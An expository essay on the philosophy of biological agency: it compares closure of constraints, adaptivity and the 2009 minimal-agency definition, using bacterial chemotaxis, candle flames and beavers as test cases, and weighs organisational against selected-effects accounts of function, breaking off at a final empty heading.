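We can try this out with just four constraints from a bacterium. The membrane keeps the cell's molecules close together. An enzyme carries out the last step in making lipids, the fatty molecules that form the membrane. Ribosomes link amino acids into proteins. RNA polymerase copies stretches of DNA into RNA, including the RNA that makes up much of each ribosome. In the diagram, an arrow runs from each constraint to whatever it helps produce or maintain.

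```
RNA polymerase <--> ribosomes --> lipid enzyme --> membrane
                        ^                             |
                        |_____________________________|
```

Ribosomes build both the lipid enzyme and the polymerase. The enzyme supplies the membrane with lipids. The membrane holds the pieces of new ribosomes close enough to assemble, and the polymerase makes the pieces that are RNA. So every constraint has an arrow coming in and one going out. The set also meets the third condition. The polymerase and the ribosomes would form a closed pair, but the enzyme and the membrane would not, because neither produces the enzyme. A fuller diagram would include the DNA, the proteins that let food through the membrane, and hundreds of other constraints.

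These constraints work at very different speeds. The lipid enzyme completes a reaction in a fraction of a second, while a ribosome may take half a minute to build the enzyme. The ribosome barely changes in the time the enzyme takes to complete a reaction, so it can be a stable source of the enzyme. The membrane, in contrast, depends on a faster constraint. It has to hold the cell together for much longer than one reaction takes, so it needs the enzyme to repeat its reaction steadily. Montévil and Mossio show that closure always involves dependence on both slower and faster constraints. If every constraint depended on a slower one, following the dependencies round the loop would lead to ever slower constraints and never back to the start.

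### Cycles of processes

Self-maintenance could be defined more simply, as a loop of processes in which each depends on the others. Enactivists, the philosophers and scientists who follow Varela in tracing the mind back to the organisation of living things, commonly use a definition of this sort. They require a closed network of processes that are also *precarious*, meaning that each would run down if cut off from the network. *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) criticises this definition.

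Hardly anyone would say that the water cycle maintains itself in the way a cell does, although it appears to fit this description. Water evaporates from the sea and forms clouds, the clouds produce rain, the rain fills rivers, and the rivers flow back to the sea. If evaporation stopped, the rain would soon stop too, so the processes are precarious. According to Montévil and Mossio, the difference is that clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another but do not act as constraints on one another. The cycle does not produce the things that shape it, such as the sun and the ground.

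Nave's other example is the control centre of Britain's electricity network, which adjusts supply and demand to keep the transmission lines at a steady 400 kilovolts. The centre runs on electricity, so its activity depends on its own success. If it failed and its backup generators ran out of fuel, its wires and transistors would still be there, and it could carry on as before when the power returned. In a cell, the existence of the parts also depends on the cell's activity, because its enzymes and membrane fall apart if that activity stops for long.

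This seems a good reason to think closure of processes is too weak. The objection is strongest against definitions that require only mutual dependence. The 1974 definition of autopoiesis already required a network to produce its own components and make itself a distinct unit. Closure of constraints is better seen as a more exact version of that idea than as a rival.

River beds are a harder case, because a river carves and helps to maintain the channel that constrains its flow. But the bed is only one constraint, and closure needs at least two that depend on each other.

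### What the candle flame lacks

A candle flame also helps maintain the conditions for its own burning, so it raises the same difficulty. A constraint transfers no energy, so the flame's heat, which passes into the wax, is not a constraint on the wax's melting. The air current that the heat sets up is a better candidate. Its shape affects how much oxygen reaches the flame and stays roughly the same as air flows through it.

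For closure, the current would have to depend directly on another constraint that the flame helps to maintain. The wick is a constraint, since it draws up the melted wax, but the candle maker put it there and the flame slowly destroys it. The cup of wax around the wick is a better candidate. The current of rising air cools the rim of the candle while the centre melts, which helps to keep the cup in shape, and the cup holds the pool of wax that feeds the flame.

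The cup and the current come close to closure but fall short because the current depends on the cup only indirectly. The wax collected in the cup must still climb the wick, turn to vapour and burn before it can drive the air. Ruling out this pair therefore depends on requiring direct dependence, and Montévil and Mossio acknowledge that they give no theoretical justification for that requirement. They suggest only that looser dependence would probably not allow anything as complex and tightly coordinated as an organism.

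Even without that requirement, a flame would differ greatly from a bacterium. A flame might have two constraints that sustain each other, but nearly everything else it needs comes ready-made. In a bacterium, hundreds of constraints depend on one another, including those that extract energy from food. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure highly unlikely outside biology, though they allow that it might occur in ecosystems.

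### Where does the system end?

In an autopoietic system, the membrane marks the boundary. This criterion is harder to apply when the membrane breaks, and von Kamp asks whether a simulated cell with a gap in its wall is still autopoietic while it waits for repair. Closure of constraints handles this case fairly well. Because the constraints work at different speeds, closure is observable only over a period long enough for the slower ones to act. A gap that soon closes falls within that period, so it need not count as a loss of closure. Frozen embryos are harder to handle, because the period would have to run from before the freezing until after the thaw.

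If closure defines the system, the system consists of the constraints in the closed set, and everything else is environment. The system's boundary need not be a physical wall. But a closed set can be part of a larger one. The ribosomes and the polymerase in the diagram depend on each other, as do an animal's heart and lungs, yet nobody wants to count either pair as an organism. Montévil and Mossio therefore attribute closure only to the largest known set of mutually dependent constraints.

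This solution causes a problem when two organisms cannot live without each other. The largest closed set may then include both of them, in which case neither has closure by itself. Requiring direct dependence excludes some of these cases. If some people in a group hunt and others cook, they rely on one another, but several steps separate the hunt from the upkeep of anyone's body. But a close symbiosis between two cells may involve direct dependence in both directions, in which case the requirement does not exclude it.

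For such cases Montévil and Mossio propose to measure how densely the dependencies are packed in space. The measurement starts with a small volume V inside one of the cells, where K(V) is the number of dependencies within V. As the volume expands, K(V) rises quickly until V takes in the whole cell, including the membrane, on which many of the other processes depend. Beyond the membrane K(V) barely rises until the volume reaches the other cell. The boundaries are where the increase drops sharply. The method gives an answer in degrees, whereas closure was supposed to give a yes or no, and choosing the starting volume requires a rough idea of where the cells are. So far the proposal has been illustrated only with a toy example, and no one has made the measurement on real cells.

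Each cell in an animal's body has closure, and so does the animal. Montévil and Mossio argue that a single cell usually makes too little difference to count as a constraint on the animal's processes. The wall of an artery channels the blood, for example, but no single cell in it does. A cell's closure can therefore exist within the animal's and remain distinct from it.

Nobody has listed all the constraints in even one organism. Von Kamp noted in 2002 that the simplest known bacteria needed 265 to 350 genes in the laboratory, and that biologists did not know what about 100 of them did. So no completed diagram shows that the parts of a cell form a single closed set.

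A closed set of constraints can also be unable to respond to conditions that threaten it. The definition does not require a cell to detect that its food is running out, or to do anything about it.

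## When does staying alive become acting?

The simulated membrane of 1974 repairs itself, but nothing in the model would respond if substrate ran low. The catalyst would make fewer links, gaps would stay open longer, and the membrane would eventually fall apart. A tornado also sustains its own pattern of moving air, but Barandiaran (2025) remarks in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that it disappears when the weather changes and can do nothing to survive. Both systems maintain themselves only while conditions happen to suit them.

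### Alive but in trouble

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that autopoiesis draws only one line, between existing and not existing. A self-producing system may survive many disturbances, but the theory gives no sense in which one of these is worse for the system than another. Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*, the capacity to detect a drift towards the limits of viability and to counteract it. (A system is viable while it stays within the range of conditions in which it can go on existing.)

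A small model makes the difference clear. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, describes a cell by the concentration A of the molecules that its metabolism makes and the concentration F of its food. Existing A turns food into more A, and A also decays. With Egbert's choice of constants, A changes at the rate

dA/dt = −0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A

The first term is the production reaction running in reverse, the middle term is production, and the last term is decay. The cell dies if A falls to 0 and bursts if A reaches 8.

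Suppose F stays at 1.2. A cell that starts with A = 3 makes molecules faster than it loses them, so A climbs to about 5.6 and stays there. A cell that starts with A = 2 loses molecules faster than it makes them, so it dwindles away. Both cells are alive and rebuilding themselves at the start, but the second will die unless F rises above 1.3 for a while. If it is adaptive, rather than merely self-maintaining, it does something to raise F, such as swimming to a richer spot or letting more food through its membrane.

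*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes a passage in which Di Paolo describes an action as an event with four phases. The system senses a bad tendency, a mechanism starts, the tendency reverses, and the mechanism switches off. So an action has a beginning and an end, whereas metabolism has to continue for as long as the cell lives.

Adaptivity doesn't always involve the outside world. A cell could respond to a shortage by slowing its metabolism. The philosopher of biology Alvaro Moreno and his colleagues distinguish *constitutive* processes that build and maintain the system, such as making an enzyme, from *interactive* processes that govern its exchanges with its surroundings, such as swimming. On their view, agency lies in the interactive processes, provided they help sustain the constitutive processes that produced them.

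### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde combined these ideas in a now-standard definition of minimal agency. They began with three conditions that they considered each necessary and together sufficient.

The *individuality* condition requires an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If agents were individuals only in that sense, each would need an observer to pick it out. That observer would also be an agent and need another observer, and so on without end.

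*Interactional asymmetry* is the condition that the system, and not only its surroundings, modulates how the two interact. Barandiaran and colleagues considered two simpler ways to express this, but both face counterexamples. The first is that the agent supplies the energy for the interaction. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind, yet gliding still seems to be something the bird does. The second is that changes in the agent statistically precede changes in the environment. A person who dives off a cliff and one who falls follow much the same path, except for a split second at the top, so statistical measures would probably miss the difference.

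They settled on a weaker idea, that an agent changes the terms of the interaction:

```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp    = H_T(S),   where p belongs to Q
```

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how each affects the other. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike, but the third lets the agent's state modulate, or alter, some of the conditions, p, over an interval of time T. For example, a diver's leg muscles are part of S. When they push off, they remove the support of the ground, which is part of p, and gravity pulls the diver down. The same push in the middle of a field would produce only a hop, so the effect of a modulation depends on the other conditions in Q. An agent must modulate conditions systematically and repeatedly, though not necessarily continuously.

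The third condition is *normativity*. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease comes from within the body, but it is not an action. Barandiaran and colleagues think this is because the tremor is not guided by any standard of the person's own. Agents can succeed or fail by such a standard, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the laws of nature. The standard has to come from the agent's own organisation, so it isn't enough that an observer finds the behaviour useful.

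They tried out the conditions on five cases:

| Case | An individual? | Active source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
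| Bacterium swimming under the influence of its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten shows why a norm isn't enough. It needs to stay warm, and it does, but its mother regulates the temperature. In osmosis, the contents of the cell may likewise reach a healthy balance without the cell doing anything to cause it.

Barandiaran and colleagues classify the person with a tremor and the bacterium as active because each is the "energetic and dynamic source" of its movements. Their classifications don't follow neatly from the equations, and their reason is close to the two tests they had just found inadequate.

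### The definition clause by clause

The three conditions tell us what to look for in an agent, but not what sort of system could meet them. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore gave a *generative* definition, which describes an organisation that would produce all three. A system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if:

1. S is an open autonomous system in E. This means that:
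   - 1.1: S is a network in which every process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and in which any process would tend to run down if isolated from the network;
   - 1.2: E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects;
   - 1.3: S depends on certain conditions, which S specifies and which depend in turn on E.
2. S modulates C adaptively. This means that:
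   - 2.1: S alters the constraints that determine the coupling;
   - 2.2: the alteration contributes to maintaining some of the processes that constitute S.

Agency is relative to a coupling, so one person can be an agent in reaching for a glass and not in trembling.

Clause 1.1 sets the condition for individuality. It rules out a thermostat, because the metal strip lasts just as well outside the circuit, and on most readings it also rules out a software agent. But it requires only mutually dependent processes, so Nave's example of the control centre of Britain's electricity network appears to meet it. The centre also adjusts the electricity supply it runs on, so it appears to satisfy clause 2, which would make it an agent.

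Taken literally, clause 1.2 oddly excludes the sun from a plant's environment, because the plant has no effect on the sun. Presumably the environment includes the sunlight that reaches the leaves, which the plant affects by absorbing it.

Norms come from clauses 1.1 and 1.3 together. A bacterium's enzymes determine which sugars it can live on, and its surroundings determine whether those sugars are available. Clause 2 adds the asymmetry, because the bacterium changes how it moves through its surroundings in a way that helps keep its metabolism going.

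The definition doesn't mention life. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since the processes in clause 1.1 could be patterns of nerve activity or social habits as well as chemical reactions. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, uses this to ask whether groups, and systems made up of people and machines, can be autonomous agents. The claim that life is sufficient applies only to living systems in conditions that require them to regulate their interactions. A dormant spore is alive, but it isn't doing anything that would make it an agent.

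### Climbing a gradient in the dark

*Chemotaxis* is movement towards or away from a chemical, and it is best studied in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacterium swims forward in stretches called *runs*, separated by tumbles. *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion. Implications for Chemotaxis* reports that it swims at about 20 micrometres a second, with runs averaging about 1 second and tumbles about 0.1 second.

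Measurements vary with the conditions in which the cells grow and swim. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* reports on 2,551 cells, with typical runs of 0.64 seconds, tumbles of 0.19 seconds and an average speed of 40 micrometres a second. The average change of direction was 57 degrees. If the new directions were random, the average would be 90 degrees, so a cell tends to keep some of its old heading.

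Without a gradient, the cell wanders at random like a diffusing molecule, with a diffusion coefficient D of about 100 square micrometres a second. The typical distance x it moves along any one line in time t follows x² = 2Dt. Moving one millimetre takes about 5,000 seconds, or well over an hour, and the cell is as likely to have gone the wrong way as the right one.

Because the cell is only about 2 micrometres long, the concentration of food hardly differs between its two ends, so the cell compares concentrations over time as it swims. Receptors in its membrane respond quickly when food molecules bind to them, and a slower chemical change in the receptors cancels the response over the next few seconds. The signal that reaches the motors therefore depends on how the present concentration differs from the recent one.

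Experimenters can see this comparison by fixing one of the cell's filaments to a surface and giving the cell a brief pulse of an attractive chemical. *How the Motility Pattern of Bacteria Affects Their Dispersal and Chemotaxis* describes a response in two phases. The motor first spends more time than usual turning in the direction that produces runs. It then spends less time than usual doing so, because the concentration of the chemical is now lower than it was in the recent past.

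The comparison makes runs last longer when they lead towards food. Earlier studies cited in *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium* found runs up the gradient to be about 1.5 times as long as runs down it. Suppose upward runs last 1.2 seconds and downward runs 0.8 seconds. At 20 micrometres a second, the cell swims 24 micrometres on an upward run and 16 on a downward one. Most runs are at an angle to the gradient, so on average only about half of this 8-micrometre difference is progress towards food. The cell gains about 4 micrometres every 2.2 seconds, including two tumbles. That is less than a tenth of its swimming speed, but it takes the cell a millimetre up the gradient in about nine minutes.

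This looks like modulation in the sense of clause 2.1, where the condition the cell alters is its chance of tumbling. It is less clear whether the cell does so according to its own norms. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolise and ignores others that it metabolises extensively. Metabolism builds the sensors and motors, but on Adler's account it doesn't influence them from moment to moment.

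This is awkward for the 2009 definition. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem acts as an external constraint on the agent if it regulates according to a fixed norm, whatever the state of the rest of the agent. The link from receptor to motor seems to be such a subsystem. The bacterium in their list of cases is one whose swimming does depend on its metabolism.

Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, address this problem by separating the establishing of a norm from the following of it. A cell's metabolism establishes a norm by determining what change in the surroundings would bring the cell out of danger. The cell's behaviour follows that norm if its effects tend towards that change. By this test, a fixed link can be norm-following as long as it usually leads the cell to what it needs.

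### Swimming without sensors

*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) simulates cells that have no sensors for food. Each cell contains a catalyst that makes more of itself from a material and a source of energy, and that decays. The only link between metabolism and movement is that the chance of tumbling is proportional to the concentration of catalyst. A hungry cell therefore makes long runs and wanders, while a well-fed cell tumbles so often that it stays put. *E. coli* does the reverse and tumbles less when conditions improve. Egbert's *Adaptation from interactions between metabolism and behaviour* sums up this kind of strategy as "If I am healthy now, keep doing the same".

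In each trial, 100 cells started evenly spread over a square 200 units wide. When both ingredients were most concentrated in one place, the cells gathered there. They gathered there much less when a second usable food was available everywhere, because they were already well fed where they were.

In another experiment, two foods lay in different corners and cells gathered at both. When the experimenters added a chemical that made one food unusable, the cells stopped gathering at it but still gathered at the other. A cell with a fixed link from a food receptor to its motor would have kept swimming towards the useless food.

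The simulated cells also moved away from a toxin for which they had no receptor. When the two ingredients were in separate places, one attracted only the cells that had already picked up the other. The last experiment included a patch of toxin, and the two ingredients increased in different directions. The cells collected where the combination best supported their metabolism, even though neither ingredient was most concentrated there. Egbert and colleagues imagine two compounds that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. A cell of this kind could avoid either compound alone and approach the two together, whereas a cell with fixed links would have to evolve special machinery to do so.

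The simulation gives less support to the link between agency and self-production than it might seem to. Egbert and colleagues report that the catalyst doesn't strictly have to make more of itself, and that a simpler reaction would have produced much of the same behaviour. The behaviour arises because movement depends on an internal quantity that rises in good conditions and falls in bad ones. A robot that looks for its charger when its battery runs low also has such a quantity. The model also assumes that the membrane already exists, that swimming uses no energy and that the food never runs out.

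Some real bacteria seem to steer by their metabolism. When researchers block *Azospirillum brasilense* from metabolising an attractive chemical, it loses its attraction to that chemical but not to others. Even *E. coli* can still perform a limited kind of chemotaxis after researchers remove most of its usual signalling machinery.

In Egbert's 2013 model, steering by metabolism alone can kill a cell. A cell that responds only to a low level of A keeps adding food until A has recovered, and by then there may be so much food that the cell bursts. A cell that ignores its metabolism and always keeps F at 1.2 is safe if A = 3 but starves if A = 2. Egbert compared three simple strategies of these kinds and found that each one fails from some starting points that a cell could survive. A cell that switched between responding to food and responding to its metabolism survived in more cases than any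 of them.

### Habits that keep themselves going

If the self-maintaining network doesn't have to be a metabolism, the most developed alternative is a habit. In *sensorimotor autonomy*, a pattern of sensing and moving maintains itself by creating the conditions for its own repetition. Someone who smokes on the balcony after dinner strengthens the connection between the balcony and smoking, which makes the next cigarette more likely. In an example from *Attention is all they need* (2024), a smoker becomes a parent, and the change of surroundings may gradually break up the processes that supported the habit, until it dies out.

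What sustains a habit can harm the body. Cigarettes, for example, sustain the habit of smoking but damage the lungs. Habits therefore give enactivists a kind of norm that does not reduce to biological need. But if whatever maintains itself is an agent, the smoking habit would be an agent, and the smoker would be part of what maintains it. Enactivists avoid this conclusion by identifying the agent with a whole network of habits, so that a bad habit is one that endangers the network.

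In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) applied the 2009 definition to habits, using a simple simulated robot. The robot's sensors and motors are connected to a medium that records how their values change as the robot moves. When similar values come up again, the medium pushes the motors to repeat what they did before. The records fade with time, but repetition renews them, so a pattern of behaviour lasts only if the robot keeps performing it.

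Egbert argues that some of the resulting structures count as autonomous individuals, and that they can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that favour their own viability. That supports the claim that agency doesn't require life, because nothing in the robot metabolises. But the dependence goes mostly one way, since the habits need the robot and the medium, which would exist just as well without them. In an animal, by contrast, habits such as foraging help keep the animal's body alive.

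### What counts as modulation?

To distinguish modulating an interaction from merely taking part in it, we have to separate the conditions p from the states S and E. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that how to separate them is often the modeler's choice. In a model of a thermostat, we could treat the position of the switch as a condition that the metal strip alters. The thermostat then modulates how the heater affects the room, and it meets the asymmetry condition. Or we could model the same thermostat with the switch's position as one more changing state, in which case there are only two coupled systems and no modulation.

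They reply that some conditions, such as a diver's relation to the edge of a cliff, cannot be rewritten as ordinary variables. That may be true of the diver, but it doesn't help much with the thermostat or the bacterium. In practice, the other two conditions do most to exclude thermostats.

Barandiaran's 2025 paper relies more on energy. It renames the second condition "causal asymmetry" and makes the ability to do work central to agency. In its simplest example, a ring of reactions produces a membrane, which must let food in slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst but fast enough to keep the reactions going. If the cell adjusts the flow to its needs, that is a minimal action. If the membrane always let food through in the same way, the process would be passive, like the osmosis in the 2009 example.

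Clause 2.2 is also too broad. A candle flame alters the cup of wax that feeds it, which helps it to keep burning. If we accept the heat, the vapour and the air current as a network under clause 1.1, the flame meets the whole definition. We can exclude it by reading "adaptive" in Di Paolo's stronger sense, which requires a system to detect and counteract a drift towards its limits. The flame does not do this, because it melts wax in the same way whether or not it is about to go out.

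### Acting on what comes next

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also object that the 2009 approach is too permissive, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats can all return to a stable state. This is a little unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, who never held that a return to stability was enough. But the alternative that López-Díaz and Gershenson propose does change the definition. They distinguish four conditions that other writers often run together:

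- *Autonomy*: a system regenerates the constraints that constitute it, while matter passes through it.
- *Goal-directedness*: what the system does is biased towards keeping it viable.
- *Agency*: the system modulates its coupling with the environment in an anticipatory way, and the anticipation arises from its own organisation.
- *Open-endedness*: the system can rebuild the very variables and norms that define its future viability.

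They derive these from a formal model of how a cell fabricates and assembles its parts. Such models usually leave out time, but López-Díaz and Gershenson include it, arguing that constraints act, decay and are rebuilt at different speeds, so a cell can regenerate itself only over time. They then delete relations from the full model to see which abilities disappear. This gives a partial ordering of kinds of organisation, which they do not present as a sequence of evolutionary stages.

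Requiring anticipation changes which bacteria look most like agents. *E. coli* treats a rise in concentration over the past few seconds as a sign that conditions ahead will be better, which is at least a rudimentary form of anticipation. The sensorless cells of 2010 respond only to how well fed they currently are. They fit the 2009 definition better than *E. coli* does, because their whole metabolism controls their swimming, but they seem to fit the 2026 definition worse.

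### Who draws the boundary?

Barandiaran and colleagues hoped for a definition that someone could apply almost automatically. Given a model with unlabelled variables, a person could use the definition to identify the system, its environment and its norms, and to tell whether the system was acting. They admit that their own definition falls short. They leave open, for example, whether features of the environment that continually depend on an agent should count as part of it.

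A beaver's dam holds back a pond that protects the beaver from predators, and the pond would gradually leak away if the beaver stopped repairing the dam. The pond's upkeep therefore depends on processes in the beaver and helps to sustain them, which is all that clause 1.1 requires for it to belong to the network. But if the pond is part of the beaver, then mending the dam is internal maintenance, like mending a membrane. It would be an action on the environment only if the pond lay outside the beaver. Most people would say that a beaver acts when it mends its dam, so they must be drawing the boundary more narrowly than clause 1.1 does.

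## Do organisms have goals of their own, or do we read goals into them?

A beaver that neglects its dam loses the pond that protects it, and most people would say it has failed at something, whereas a river that breaks through its bank hasn't failed at anything. Barandiaran and colleagues relied on this difference when they required an agent to have a norm of its own. A critic can reply that the beaver and the river both do only what the laws of physics allow, and that the beaver's failure exists only in our description of it.

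### From self-maintenance to success and failure

The usual defence of such norms starts from self-maintenance. We can set out the version that Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) give in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* in five steps:

1. An organism exists only while certain conditions hold, such as a steady supply of energy.
2. Those conditions would lapse without the organism's own activity.
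3. So the organism's continued existence depends on what it does.
4. So its activity matters to the organism itself, and not only to someone observing it.
5. So the organism has a standard of its own. Its activity succeeds if it helps to maintain the conditions of the organism's existence, and fails if it doesn't.

The first three steps are ordinary biology, and the dispute is about the last two. The argument doesn't require the organism to want anything or to know what it needs. The argument fails for a thermostat at step 2, because a thermostat would last just as well in a cold room.

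The five-step argument also applies to a candle flame. Mossio and colleagues accept this. They say that a flame's chemical reactions continue partly because of the heat they give off, so we can legitimately explain the reactions by that effect. Many people will think an argument proves too much if it gives a flame a standard of success. The stricter definition of closure that Montévil and Mossio published in 2015 would exclude the flame, though only narrowly. But none of the five steps depends on how many constraints a system has, so a defender still needs a reason why burning matters less to a flame than swimming does to a bacterium. The best candidate is adaptivity, which a bacterium has and a flame lacks.

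### What a heart is for

The same reasoning yields an account of what the parts of an organism are for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping seems to be its function. According to Mossio and colleagues, a trait has a function in a system if and only if:

1. the trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation;
2. that organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait;
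3. the system is *differentiated*, meaning that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets the first condition by circulating blood, which carries nutrients to the cells and waste away from them. It meets the second because the body builds and feeds it, and the third because the body also produces lungs, kidneys and other parts. Oxygen helps to maintain the body too, but it has no function because the body doesn't produce it. The parts of a flame have no functions either, because they all contribute to a single pattern.

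A function need not be vital. A person whose eyes stop working can find other ways to get food and move around, and so maintains a somewhat different organisation. The account also defines functions rather broadly. Under it, the sound of the heart has a secondary function if it helps a doctor diagnose the patient, and a nose has the secondary function of holding up glasses.

The main rival is the *selected-effects* theory, on which a trait's function is whatever effect led natural selection to favour it in earlier generations. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which is why hearts exist today, while the noise their hearts made presumably made no difference. The theory easily explains malfunction. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, because selection favoured hearts for pumping.

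In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne apply the same idea to goals. On their view, an organism's goals are outcomes that improve its chances of passing on its genes, such as finding a mate or fighting off an infection, and it seeks them because past selection favoured doing so. The only other goals they recognise are those that humans, and perhaps a few other animals with complex nervous systems, represent in their minds.

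Mossio and colleagues object that a trait's history doesn't show what the trait does for the organism now. They hold that a trait that has become useless has lost its function, though on the selected-effects theory it still has one.

### An organism without ancestors

The two theories disagree most clearly about an organism that has no evolutionary history. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical copy of him. Suppose the lightning produced a dog instead. The dog's heart pumps blood, and the dog looks for food, without which it would starve. On the selected-effects theory, the heart has no function and the search for food has no biological goal, because the dog has no ancestors on which selection could have acted. Ruth Millikan, one of the theory's main defenders, accepts this consequence. On the organisational account, the heart has a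 function as soon as it helps keep the dog alive.

Defenders of selected effects can reply that no such dog will ever exist, but every new trait also starts out without a history of selection. Suppose a mutation lets one bacterium digest a sugar that its relatives can't, and this sugar is the only food around. The new enzyme is keeping the cell alive, yet selection hasn't had time to favour it. It seems odd to say that the enzyme will acquire a function only later. The organisational account is more relevant to whether organisms are agents now.

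The organisational approach has more trouble with defects. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, considers a goat born with two legs that manages to survive. The goat is defective if natural selection sets the standard, but if the standard is viability, it is as good a whole as any other. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno could avoid this result because they define a dysfunction relative to a class of similar systems, and this goat falls short of other goats. However, they concede that what the class includes depends on context. The standard then comes from comparing the goat with other animals, which fits badly with the claim that an organism has a standard of its own.

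### Goals that cost a life

Males of the marsupial genus *Antechinus* mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, liver damage and internal bleeding, and die soon afterwards. DiFrisco and Gawne add that males live longer if experimenters prevent them from mating. If an organism's only standard is its own survival, a male that mates is failing badly, whereas on the selected-effects theory he is doing what selection favoured.

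Mossio and colleagues (2009) conceded that reproductive traits have no function for the individual organism. They proposed that these traits have a function in a larger system of many organisms over many generations, which produces individuals and depends on them to continue, but they admitted that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, extended the account to traits that contribute to maintenance across generations. This gives the reproductive organs a function, but it also changes whose goal is at issue, because if a line of descent is what maintains itself, the male's mating serves the line's standard rather than his own.

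Self-sacrifice raises the same issue. When an animal's damaged cell destroys itself, the animal benefits. The animal also produces and maintains the machinery the cell uses to destroy itself, so that machinery has a function in the animal. A honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder fits this pattern only if the colony, like the animal, is a self-maintaining whole.

Suicide is a harder case, because the goal belongs to the person and not to anything larger. Someone who chooses to die and does so achieves an aim but fails completely by the standard of self-maintenance. Enactivists can reply that people have other norms, since habits and ways of life also maintain themselves and can conflict with the needs of the body. This works fairly well for someone who dies for a cause, because other people may carry on the way of life that the death was meant to protect, but less well for someone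 who simply wants to stop living, because that person's habits end too. Enactivists can also point out that only a creature that has kept itself alive can form such an aim. That is true, and it explains how creatures with goals can exist, but it doesn't explain what their goals are.

### Needs and oughts

A bacterium needs sugar to go on living, but it follows that the bacterium *ought* to get sugar only if we add that it ought to go on living. A hurricane needs warm water, but nobody thinks anything has gone wrong when it reaches land and dies out. Critics can therefore say that the argument assumes at step 4 what it was meant to prove, that continuing to exist is good for the organism.

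Defenders reply that an organism must behave in certain ways or cease to exist, and that this is a fact about the organism regardless of what anyone else thinks of it. They don't mean a moral "ought". Cuciniello describes a norm in this sense as the dependence of an organism's existence on its properties and activities, and says the notion is still contentious. We can use such a norm to identify which activities keep an organism going, but not to justify why it should keep going. That may be enough for a theory of agency, which has to distinguish success from failure but not right from wrong.

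Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, objects that this standard is still too crude. An animal that tries to catch an insect and misses has failed, but it doesn't die. A defender can answer by measuring viability in degrees. In Egbert's model, when food is held at 1.2, a cell whose internal concentration falls below about 2.4 can't recover unless its food supply improves. A fall from 5 to 3 doesn't kill the cell but brings it closer to that point. On this view, an activity can fail by making the organism less likely to survive. But one missed insect makes very little difference to a healthy animal's survival, so the miss counts as a failure only in a very weak sense, even though the animal completely failed to catch the insect.

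### The tadpole's gills

Even if self-maintenance gives organisms a goal, it may not explain the variety of things they do. Cuciniello distinguishes two versions of the organisational approach to determine which purposes it can explain by natural causes alone.

In the *minimal* version, an organism's goal is to maintain its own stable organisation. The philosopher Thomas Teufel argues that no such account can work. For a whole to be the cause and effect of itself, the whole that acts must be the same as the whole that results. But the parts change in between, and a whole made of different parts is strictly a different whole. Cuciniello replies that the whole consists of relations between constraints, not of particular molecules. The heart depends on the oxygen that the lungs take in, and the lungs depend on the blood that the heart pumps, whichever molecules make up the two organs at the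 time. This account doesn't require a cause to act from the future or the organism to act on its own parts from above.

Cuciniello concludes that the minimal version succeeds but covers only physiological upkeep. It can't easily explain development. If a tadpole's goal is to maintain its present organisation, it is strange that its own regulatory processes dismantle its gills and tail.

Leonardo Bich and Derek Skillings have proposed a way to include development, which Cuciniello calls the *regulative* version. On their view, a developing animal maintains itself at each stage as it then is, while regulatory processes control the change from one organisation to the next. They deny that a tadpole is an intermediate stage on the way to a frog, and so avoid saying that it aims at a future state. But if the organisation changes, it is unclear what is maintaining *itself*. We also need to know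 why regulation leads to a frog and not something else.

Advocates of the approach sometimes answer that the regulatory systems evolved to work in this way. Cuciniello points out that the goals would then come from natural selection, as the rival theory holds. The same difficulty arises for *E. coli*, whose swimming depends on a fixed link from receptor to motor. Cuciniello tentatively suggests that organisms help to direct the evolution that shapes their goals, so that a purpose can belong to a lineage as well as to an individual. A simpler response is to combine the two theories, so that selection would explain why organisms pursue particular things and self-maintenance would explain why success or failure matters to them. But an organism's goals would then not arise entirely from its own organisation.

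### Does it help to call organisms agents?

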